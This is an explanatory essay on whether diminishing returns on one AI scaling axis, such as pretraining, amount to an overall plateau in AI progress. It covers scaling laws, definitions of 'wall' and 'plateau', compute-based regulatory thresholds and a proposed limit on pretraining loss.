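# Whether a wall on one scaling axis counts as an AI plateau

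## Ways of spending compute on AI, and how the wall dispute began

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make them more capable by training a bigger model on more text, giving a trained model more practice on problems with checkable answers, or letting the finished model work longer on each question. Each of these is a scaling axis, an input that a developer can increase in the expectation of a better system. All of them use compute, the arithmetic that computer chips perform, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

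Since 2022, critics and at times prominent insiders have said that AI is hitting a wall. Much of their evidence has concerned a single axis, training larger models on more text. Others usually reply that the best systems kept improving, by other means where necessary. Both sides can have their facts right and still disagree, because they have not settled whether a person who predicted a wall was right if one axis stalls and progress continues along another.

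### From raw text to a finished answer

A model that will later be given a problem from a school mathematics competition begins as a network of perhaps hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. In pretraining, developers run a very large corpus of text through the network, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network is trained only to assign a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really came next would have received higher probabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of drawing on the intelligence that pretraining produces.

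A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering questions. Given a competition problem, it may well write another problem, because that is what tends to come next in a problem collection. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes this. In its older form, people rewarded the answers they liked. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the newer form as a kind of gym, where the model attempts tasks with clear correct answers, such as programs or proofs. Software checks each attempt and rewards the successful ones, which adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. The article credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining.

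Then the developers freeze the parameters and users start asking questions. The model can no longer learn in the ordinary sense, but it can use more inference compute by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or making repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1, reports results on the AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. The older GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. The gain from 12% to 74% came from both RL training and longer reasoning, while the gain from 74% to 83% came from inference compute alone, since the parameters stayed the same.

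A harness is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For the competition problem, a harness might let the model run a short program to check a sum before it answers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies knowledge, the training after it gives the model access to that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. This is a useful first picture, but slightly too simple. For instance, RL training itself uses a lot of inference, because the model has to produce an attempt before anything can grade it.

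### Pretraining loss and the scaling law

Pretraining loss is a pretrained model's average error when it predicts unseen text, and lower is better. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The loss on the sentence is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (2.30, 0.69 and 1.61), which is 1.53. If the model had given "chocolate" 0.4, the loss would have been 1.30. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 4.6 for a loss of 1.53, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among four or five equally likely words.

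Loss measures only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that it does not depend on RL training at all. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but different capability scores. GPT-4o scored 127 and the later reasoning model o3 scored 149, with much of the difference coming from RL.

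The relation between pretraining compute and loss is surprisingly regular. Researchers commonly write it as

L(C) = A/C^α + E

L is the loss and C is the compute spent on pretraining. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable and the next word could be "chocolate" or "cheese". Researchers estimate the other two constants from many training runs. A sets how far the curve starts above E, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how fast it falls. The term A/C^α is the reducible loss, the only part that compute can remove.

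If α = 0.05, ten times the compute divides the reducible loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which cuts it by about 11%. Another tenfold increase, making a hundredfold in all, cuts what is left by 11%, leaving 79% of the original. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. With a floor of 1.7 and a reducible part of 1.0, the first tenfold increase would lower the total loss from 2.70 to 2.59.

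The exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which fitted a curve with no floor. The 0.050 therefore describes the decline of the whole loss. If there is a floor, the part of the loss above it must fall faster, so the worked case probably understates the benefit of extra compute. Under the law, returns diminish with or without a floor, so a developer whose models landed exactly on the predicted curve would still find that each extra dollar lowered the loss by less than the one before. A disappointing return on a larger training run is therefore weak evidence that the law has failed. A loss above the curve would be better evidence.

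A small fall in loss does not necessarily mean a small gain in ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve results on real tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

### More compute, better data, better algorithms

Developers can lower pretraining loss without buying more compute by using better text or better algorithms, meaning network designs or training recipes that reach a lower loss with the same amount of arithmetic. These improvements shift the formula's whole curve instead of moving a developer along it, as more compute does.

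The classic case is Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it sees. They gave each its own term,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, with constants fitted afresh. A shortage of either keeps the loss up. Developers at the time were putting most of their extra compute into size. Gopher, a leading model of the day, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and they tested this by training Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Chinchilla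 averaged 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. C had not changed at all.

The same distinction matters for Anthropic's recent models. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and often far less. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported his remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The AI news site Transformer wrote in autumn 2025 that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOPs of pretraining to keep pace with the growth of earlier GPT models. People could disagree about whether Anthropic was still "scaling pretraining" depending on whether they take the phrase to mean more compute per model or lower loss.

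### How the dispute began

Both sides of the dispute start from the scaling laws of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that loss fell along a smooth power law as they increased model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trends bending at the top end, but they calculated where their laws would have to break. Their rule for allocating compute put most of any increase into larger models and increased the training text slowly, so the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below what that much text could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten. Training Gopher took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is within that range. Before any model had clearly passed this limit, the Chinchilla result changed the rule.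 Under the new rule, data should grow roughly as the square root of compute, much faster than the 2020 paper had assumed, which removed most of the reason to expect a break at that point.

The phrase comes from *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus. It appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, the same month as the Chinchilla paper. The essay made several claims that later readers have tended to run together. Marcus argued that the scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might not hold forever. Marcus also argued that the laws measure how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. The essay tentatively forecast that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", citing research on models larger than GPT-3 as evidence that scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness,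 reasoning and common sense. As a remedy, Marcus proposed a hybrid of neural networks and older, rule-based symbolic AI. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1. Alongside the exam results, it published two charts showing that accuracy on the AIME rose steadily with more RL training and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the same day that the company wanted future versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks", as quoted in *o1* (2024), a reference page on the model.

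Within two months, there were reports of trouble on the older axis, pretraining. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, a newsletter article from that November, collects the main ones. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. Its sources partly blamed a shortage of good training text. These accounts came from insiders, some of them anonymous, and none included a loss curve. Obsolete also pointed out that Sutskever had a stake in the matter, because his new company had much less money for compute than its rivals.

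Talk of new scaling laws soon followed. The summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with three o1 researchers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, mentions the discovery of "strong test-time compute scaling laws" (test-time compute is another name for inference compute). Obsolete questioned whether these made up for the old ones. The compute axis in OpenAI's charts is logarithmic and has no absolute values, so each equal gain in accuracy takes a multiple of the compute before it, and outsiders cannot tell how much compute any gain takes. That objection is sound, but it applies equally to pretraining. The same article also took the first chart to show gains from longer pretraining, but OpenAI's text attributes them to reinforcement learning. The mistake was easy to make in 2024, but it matters because it credits the supposedly stalled axis with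 the gains of its replacement. Obsolete was careful on the main point, concluding that deep learning as a whole had not hit a wall but that "returns to scaling up model pretraining are plateauing".

Two releases in 2025 seemed to bear that out. GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed many users in February, and GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer favoured a different explanation that autumn. A 10^27-FLOP run would have tied up a large share of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 specialised chips for months, and RL training offered comparable gains for a fraction of the price. If so, developers had paused the scaling of pretraining because RL training was cheaper, and the returns to pretraining may have been as good as ever. Readers of the 2024 reports could not have told which explanation was right.

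As of December 2026, the strongest released systems are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Models of this generation can carry out many, but not all, long and complicated tasks without human oversight. Both companies also have newer, unreleased models. 机器之心 lists three from Anthropic, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own measure of general capability. RL training and inference compute have received most of the attention since o1, but pretraining has also kept improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

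## What "wall" and "plateau" can mean

When reports of trouble with OpenAI's Orion model appeared in November 2024, outsiders could not tell what had gone wrong. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern listed the possibilities in a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. The training run might have broken down, or it might have gone smoothly and still left the model worse at predicting text than planned. Orion might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier jumps between generations took a hundred times or more, in which case people should have expected only a modest improvement. Or the model might have predicted text as well as planned without scoring higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, or scored higher without users finding it more useful. A headline could call any of these a wall, but as Gwern pointed out, they have different causes and different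 implications for the future of AI.

At least six claims pass under the words "wall" and "plateau", and it helps to give each a name.

| Name | Claim | What would show it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken law | With the training recipe unchanged, loss at larger scale lies above the curve fitted to smaller runs, by more than the margin of error | Several sound runs, at more than one size, land above the curve | The largest runs land on the curve |
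| Rising cost | Loss stays on the curve, but each equal drop in loss takes more compute than the one before | Compute per unit of improvement goes up while runs stay on the curve | Equal additions of compute bring equal or larger drops in loss |
| Input shortage | Developers cannot get more of some input, such as text, power or money, at a price they will pay | Training runs stop growing in that input, although developers want more | The next generation of runs uses substantially more of it |
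| Decoupling | Loss keeps falling, but useful abilities do not improve | Models that differ only in pretraining reach lower losses but get the same scores on tasks with room for improvement | Scores on those tasks rise as loss falls |
| Overall plateau | Over a stated period, the best systems' general capability stops rising or rises far more slowly than before | The best score on a broad, fixed measure rises at less than a stated fraction of its earlier rate | The best score rises faster than that |
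| Method ceiling | The method will stop short of human-level general intelligence, however far developers scale it | No finite record could settle it; the best evidence would be a human ability that stays out of reach while every axis grows enormously | A system built by the method matches people across an agreed range of tasks |

A broken law and a decoupling are both axis walls, meaning that the returns to one scaling axis fall markedly. With a broken law, the loss itself improves less than expected, whereas with a decoupling, a lower loss brings less benefit than expected.

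These claims are easily confused. In TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down*, Gary Marcus said that researchers had made predictions from supposed mathematical laws and "the systems are not meeting them". He was claiming that the laws had broken, but the evidence, recent reports of diminishing returns, fitted a rising cost about as well. CFG's *No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall* warns against going further and inferring a hard ceiling on AI progress as a whole from plateauing returns to pretraining.

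### Diminishing returns are part of the law

In the Econlib post, the economist Scott Sumner wrote that someone who has fully absorbed ten good economics books and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much. He expected language models to face similarly diminishing returns to data. Gwern agreed, and replied that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start".

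The scaling law supports Gwern's point. The slope of its curve, −αA/C^(α+1), is always negative but gets closer to zero as compute grows. This holds for the small models of 2019 and for the largest models now. A critic who shows only that the next gain will require more compute than the last has therefore confirmed one of the law's predictions.

A scaling-law researcher who blogs as liujch1998 worked out that if compute grows by a constant factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage each year. The yearly improvement therefore keeps getting smaller, and all future improvements together cannot exceed the reducible loss that remains today. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that the compute for frontier training runs has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that its cost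 rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. With fourfold compute growth, an exponent of 0.05 and an initial reducible loss of 1.0, the loss falls by 0.067 in the first year and by 0.036 in the tenth. If costs kept rising 2.8-fold a year, the tenth year's run would cost about 10,000 times as much as the first year's.

liujch1998 calls this a "soft wall", and it is a perfectly good reason to look for another axis. But every run in the example sits exactly on the curve. Gwern, in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, takes complaints about diminishing returns to mean results worse than the known power laws would extrapolate to, which is a broken law. To test that, one needs loss plotted against compute. OpenAI's published chart has dates along the bottom, and Raschka would still like to see the version with training FLOPs. A flat stretch on the dated chart could mean that the law broke, or just that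 the company added little compute for a while.

### What follows from what

The same runs cannot show both a broken law and a rising cost, because they cannot lie both above the curve and on it. Whether an input shortage breaks a law depends on the input and the law. If money runs out, developers stop moving along the curve, but their runs stay on it. If text runs out while compute keeps growing, losses will drift above a curve L(C) that researchers fitted when both were growing. But the Chinchilla formula predicts this drift, because it has a separate term for training text that stops shrinking when the text runs out, which in effect raises the floor. The same runs would then break one scaling law and confirm another, so anyone who says "the scaling law" has failed needs to specify which one.

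People also tend to announce shortages too early. In comments at Econlib, Gwern recalls that between 2020 and 2022 people often claimed that models had already used up all the text there was. Yet Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers relied on, left out Twitter entirely. Models were training on a few million books, while Gwern estimated that Google Books held the equivalent of a few hundred million.

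Decoupling is hard to establish for a different reason. According to liujch1998, accuracy on a task usually follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, staying low for a while, climbing steeply around an inflection point and then levelling off. A flat score may therefore mean that the loss has not fallen far enough yet, or that the model has nearly mastered the test. Any comparison between models also has to hold RL training constant. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability. This gap does not establish decoupling, because o3 owed much of its ability to RL. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because, like GPT-4.5, it is not a reasoning model. It had about the same loss as o3 and scored 127, so in this one pair at least, the model with the lower loss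 was also more capable.

What counts as a plateau also depends on whose idea of "useful" one adopts. Hobbs and colleagues note that users did not prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o in the rankings of LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Yet GPT-5 had an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a person 26 minutes, while GPT-4o reached that rate only on two-minute tasks. Many users may never ask for anything that would reveal the difference.

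A broken scaling law, rising cost, input shortage or decoupling on one axis does not by itself entail an overall plateau. A plateau follows only if the other axes and better algorithms do not make up the shortfall. At OpenAI, they did make it up from 2023 to late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and credits the company's progress over that period almost entirely to reasoning models and other post-training.

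Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* also estimates how much progress would continue if pretraining loss stopped falling. It studies 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It measures them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI estimates from scores on many benchmarks. At a fixed pretraining loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Taken at face value, this predicts that progress would slow seriously but continue. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to closed models, or to a world in which pretraining really had stopped.

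The missing premise is more plausible when the shortage affects something that every axis needs. Hobbs and colleagues report a forecast that power supplies will begin to limit the growth of training runs around 2030, and RL training and inference need electricity too. Better algorithms might still help, since the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. But it is unclear how much that pace depended on growing compute, so it might not continue if compute stopped growing.

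An overall plateau also does not entail any of the four narrower claims. If governments halted development, deliberately or by accident, capability would stop rising even though every scaling law still held.

A method ceiling is a claim about where the curve ends, not how steep it is now. In terms of liujch1998's S-curves, if the inflection point for some task lay far below E, the loss that remains with unlimited compute, no amount of pretraining would bring real progress on that task, though the model might still be improving quickly at everything else. But for every task liujch1998 had worked with, the inflection point lay well above E. Hobbs and colleagues compare a stall in AI to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. An engineer who forecast in 1945 that ordinary airliners would settle below the speed of sound would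 have been right, even though airliners kept getting faster for another fifteen years.

Marcus made a claim of this kind when he later described the 2022 essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Rapid progress does not refute the claim, although progress on an ability its defenders had called unreachable would count against it. A plateau would not prove the claim either, because progress could resume, or the plateau could begin only after AI systems have passed human level.

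### Levels, slopes and stops

A new method can raise capability once, or it can raise the rate at which capability grows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take humans. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that if the acceleration from RL training stopped soon, it would only have moved the long-term trend in this measure forward by less than a year, "a one-time effect". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found evidence, on three of its four measures, that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards.

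One-off jumps can create false plateaus. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one year a new method adds an extra 8. The index rises by 18 points that year and by 10 the next. Someone who compares only those two years will report that progress has slowed by almost half, even though the underlying trend has not changed.

A slowdown is also different from a stop, and official scenarios draw the line in different places. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario of Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems show roughly zero change by 2030 on all nine of the OECD's capability indicators, from language to robotics. In "Progress Slows", each doubling of the length of task that AI can handle takes 30% longer, which means 23% fewer doublings a year. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts futures by whether the rate of advance has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate category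 for a stop. A 23% slowdown is hardly a plateau and a 90% slowdown probably is, but any exact threshold between them is a convention that people need to agree on beforehand.

People debating a plateau also need to agree on the scale. If the longest task that AI can handle grows from one hour to two, three and four hours in successive years, it grows by the same number of hours each year, but each doubling takes longer. A complete stop is less ambiguous because it looks flat on either scale.

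### Four hard cases

Suppose no developer releases a major model for a year. A chart of the best score to date will be flat all year, but that alone is not a plateau. Epoch AI checked its results by also drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models, so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Such a line can only be drawn once the next model is out. Ivanov gives the ECI's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. If the next model arrives after twelve months and scores 17 points higher, the flat year was only a gap between releases. If it scores 4 points higher, progress fell to about a quarter of its old rate, and I would call that a plateau.

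A stall that ends after 18 months was still a plateau while it lasted. The recovery refutes only the claim that the stall was permanent. Whether progress seems to have stopped also depends on the length of the measuring window. If capability rises normally for 18 months and then stands still for 18, a one-year window placed late in the period shows a complete stop, while a three-year window shows progress at half speed. Something similar has already happened on a single axis. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A critic in mid-2025 could have said correctly that the loss was barely falling, but would have been wrong to predict that this would continue.

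Progress in mathematics alone is an overall plateau under the definition, which concerns general capability, though it could still matter a great deal to mathematicians. Hobbs and colleagues classify a similar case, their "AI as a Narrow Tool" variant, as a version of "Progress Stalls". In it, systems get better at limited tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the problem-solving indicator rises from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale while the other eight indicators don't change. A composite index might give a different answer. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that mathematics drives more of Epoch's index (the ECI) at the top end, while Anthropic's (the AECI) contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out long jobs by itself. If so, the ECI could keep climbing through a mathematics-only period while the AECI went nearly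 flat. Detecting the plateau therefore requires looking at the other abilities separately.

If developers keep their better models private, "the best systems" could mean the best released systems, which are what the public can use, or the best that exist, which show how far the technology has come. These already differ, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have newer models that they have not released. Public releases alone therefore can't establish whether the technology has stalled. They could show no progress while private models improve, or a company with a stock of unreleased models could keep publishing improvements for months after its research had stopped producing them.

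## The argument for judging each scaling axis separately

Suppose a developer gets disappointing results from pretraining and finds its next gains in RL training. Someone who judges only the total sees one improvement. Someone who judges the axes separately sees that one has weakened and another has taken over. The argument for keeping separate records runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that justified very large investments in AI was specific: a given amount of compute and data would bring a predictable gain.
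2. Gains from a new axis do not restore the returns to the old one.
3. Axes differ in cost, in the tasks they help and in how long they can keep growing, so a single total hides things that a forecaster needs to know.
4. Laws and safety proposals attach to particular axes.
5. Therefore people should judge each axis on its own record, and a wall on one of them matters even while overall capability rises.

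### A promise with a number in it

In November 2024, shortly after the reports about Orion, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella told a company conference that a new scaling law was emerging for inference compute. Gary Marcus compared this shift to a shell game. He argued that "scaling" used to mean that anyone who knew a model's size, data and compute could predict almost exactly how well it would do, but now meant only that the model would probably improve by some unknown amount if developers kept increasing one input or another. A company can weigh the first kind of claim against the price of a training run much more easily than the second.

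But the old claim was never quite that specific. The scaling laws predict loss, which is not what customers pay for. Investors were relying on both a measured law relating compute to loss and a much looser expectation that lower loss would make models more useful. Marcus treated the two as one claim. Even the looser expectation had some basis, since Kaplan still describes loss as a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. The premise still holds, though, because both the law and the expectation were about pretraining, and a gain from RL does not confirm either of them.

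There are also numerical estimates for the newer axes. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times the inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute, with gains often levelling off after a few such steps. This gives a prediction, but a loose one, since three tenfold steps could be equivalent to anything from a 27-fold to a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. The ECI trend is steadier, but it can only be used to forecast progress over time, and an investor deciding whether to double a budget needs to know how much progress the extra money will bring.

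### Did the old returns come back?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a fairly careful case that pretraining weakened. Ord separates the scaling law itself, the yearly growth in pretraining compute, and the practical value of each tenfold increase. Ord thinks the law may well hold without even a kink. But compute growth for leading models slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold, and each tenfold increase became less valuable, possibly because developers had already trained on the books and had mainly things like Reddit comments left. Before OpenAI published its loss curve, Ord estimated that the boost from pretraining scale had roughly halved since before GPT-4.

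The half could come from slower growth in compute. Scaling laws work in multiples, so the push depends on the number of tenfold increases per year. Growing tenfold a year supplies one, and growing threefold supplies 0.48, so the push would halve even if each tenfold increase were worth as much as ever. But the starting rate matters a lot. Ord also cites an Epoch AI estimate that pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. A fall from fivefold to threefold leaves 68% of the push, so each tenfold increase would also have to be worth about a quarter less to bring the push down to half.

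Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. This is good evidence against an overall plateau, but it does not show whether a developer should build a larger pretraining run or whether the faster growth will last. One of Ord's critics thought that pretraining was only paused until much larger data centres opened around 2028 to 2030, and that the RL boom of 2025 to 2027 would be a one-time boost. Ord and this critic could agree on every capability score to date and still expect very different things from each axis.

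The acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 is a more serious challenge. Raschka takes the company's loss curve as evidence that pretraining never plateaued and was just boring. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set was small.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not contradict Ord, who was talking about progress from adding chips. When researchers find a recipe that reaches a lower loss with the same compute, Ord counts that as progress from adding researchers. Anthropic's modest training runs fit this explanation well, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has come to dominate the growth in capability. OpenAI's chart shows dates instead of compute, so outsiders can't use it to separate the two kinds of progress.

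The contributions of chips and researchers are hard to separate, though. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it heavily. If new chips run the experiments that produce a better recipe, then adding chips has lowered the loss, though more slowly than a bigger training run would. Ord's evidence therefore supports the claim that a bigger pretraining run with an unchanged recipe added less each year than it used to, but not the broader claim that adding chips now leads to less progress. The faster progress of 2026 does not show that the return on bigger pretraining runs has recovered.

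### Equal gains with different futures

An index of capability could rise by ten points in each of two years, first because of a larger pretraining run and then because models reason for longer. The larger model will tend to be better at nearly every task, and will cost more to run on all of them. According to Ord, longer reasoning helps most on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time. Users can spend a thousand times more on a hard mathematics problem and nothing extra on a simple one, but they pay for the longer reasoning each time they use it. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

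Marcus pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 in almost every way, whereas o1 beat GPT-4 on only some problems. He guessed that o1's method would work best in closed domains such as mathematics. That guess was too narrow, because the method has since helped a good deal with coding and computer use. But software can often check the results in those areas too.

How long an axis can keep growing depends partly on its current share of total compute. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on RL. Multiplying the RL by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it from 110 to 200, or 82%, and the one after that raises it to 1,100. If each step brought the same gain, a chart of total capability would show equal progress after each of the first two, even though the third would add far more compute than both together.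 Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it built Grok 4 in 2025. If so, another tenfold increase in RL would greatly raise the total compute needed, which a forecaster could not tell from Grok 4's test scores alone.

A critic can object that the axes are too entangled to judge separately. Ord's description of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, illustrates the problem. The program began with a network that had no knowledge of the game. To choose a move, a search program called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which made the combination play much better than the network alone. The developers then trained the network to imitate the combination's choices, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the network with search had a rating of 5,185, far above any human. Without search it still rated 3,055,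 about the level of a professional. The network without search used no extra inference, but it had learned its skill from inference run during training. Its 3,055 rating could therefore be credited to either training or inference, depending on how one counts.

The objection works against attempts to divide up the credit for past progress, but a forecaster usually doesn't need to do that. A farmer can ask what more fertiliser would do for next year's wheat without deciding what share of last year's crop was due to rain. In the same way, it makes sense to ask what ten times more RL would add to a particular model with everything else fixed, even if the answer depends on how good the model is. Developers can find out by varying one input at a time, but this is harder for outsiders, who mostly see finished models in which several inputs changed together. Ivanov gets around this by fitting a formula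 that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. But the formula adds the two effects, so it cannot show whether later training works better on a stronger base model.

### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers also chose an axis, training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that this seemed sensible because governments could track the chips and energy that big pretraining runs needed, scaling laws roughly predicted what a run would produce, and only a few rich companies could afford one. Lawmakers could therefore use a threshold to pick out the likely strongest models without burdening everyone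 else.

Compute used for inference after release doesn't count towards such a threshold. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference improves performance as much as using about 5.6 times the pretraining compute, which is within the range Ord cites. It also assumes that the gains continue through four such increases, which is optimistic. Ord reads the EU rule as counting compute used for inference during training, though Caputo thought the Act's wording might have to be read somewhat loosely to cover reasoning models.

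Better algorithms are probably the larger gap by now. In October 2025 Ord could still defend the thresholds on the grounds that the most capable models would probably use a lot of training compute. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models weaken that defence because they advanced the frontier with training compute below 10^26. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25.

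Regulators have reason to track individual scaling axes even when they can test what models can do. Caputo points out that officials have to decide which models deserve their limited attention, and that a simple number is likely to settle this in practice. The EU Act already lets the Commission designate a model because of its capabilities, but as long as a law uses such a number, somebody has to check whether it still tracks capability. That requires records of both training compute and what the models can do.

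### Should developers agree on a limit for loss?

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a limit based on pretraining loss. Unlike a limit on compute, it would also cover progress from better algorithms, because they lower the loss too. In a passage quoted in full by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he argues that surprising new capabilities mainly come from better prediction of text. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test set reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and would not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November, so at the recent pace the company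 would reach 0.70 in under three months.

Comparing models from different laboratories is difficult but probably still possible. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 6, but one splits it into four tokens and the other into six, their average losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0. The second would look closer to the limit only because it uses more tokens. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and Ivanov did so when comparing open-weight models.

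In a reply on 4 December, Kaplan raised three deeper problems. One was that loss does not reflect gains from RL, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

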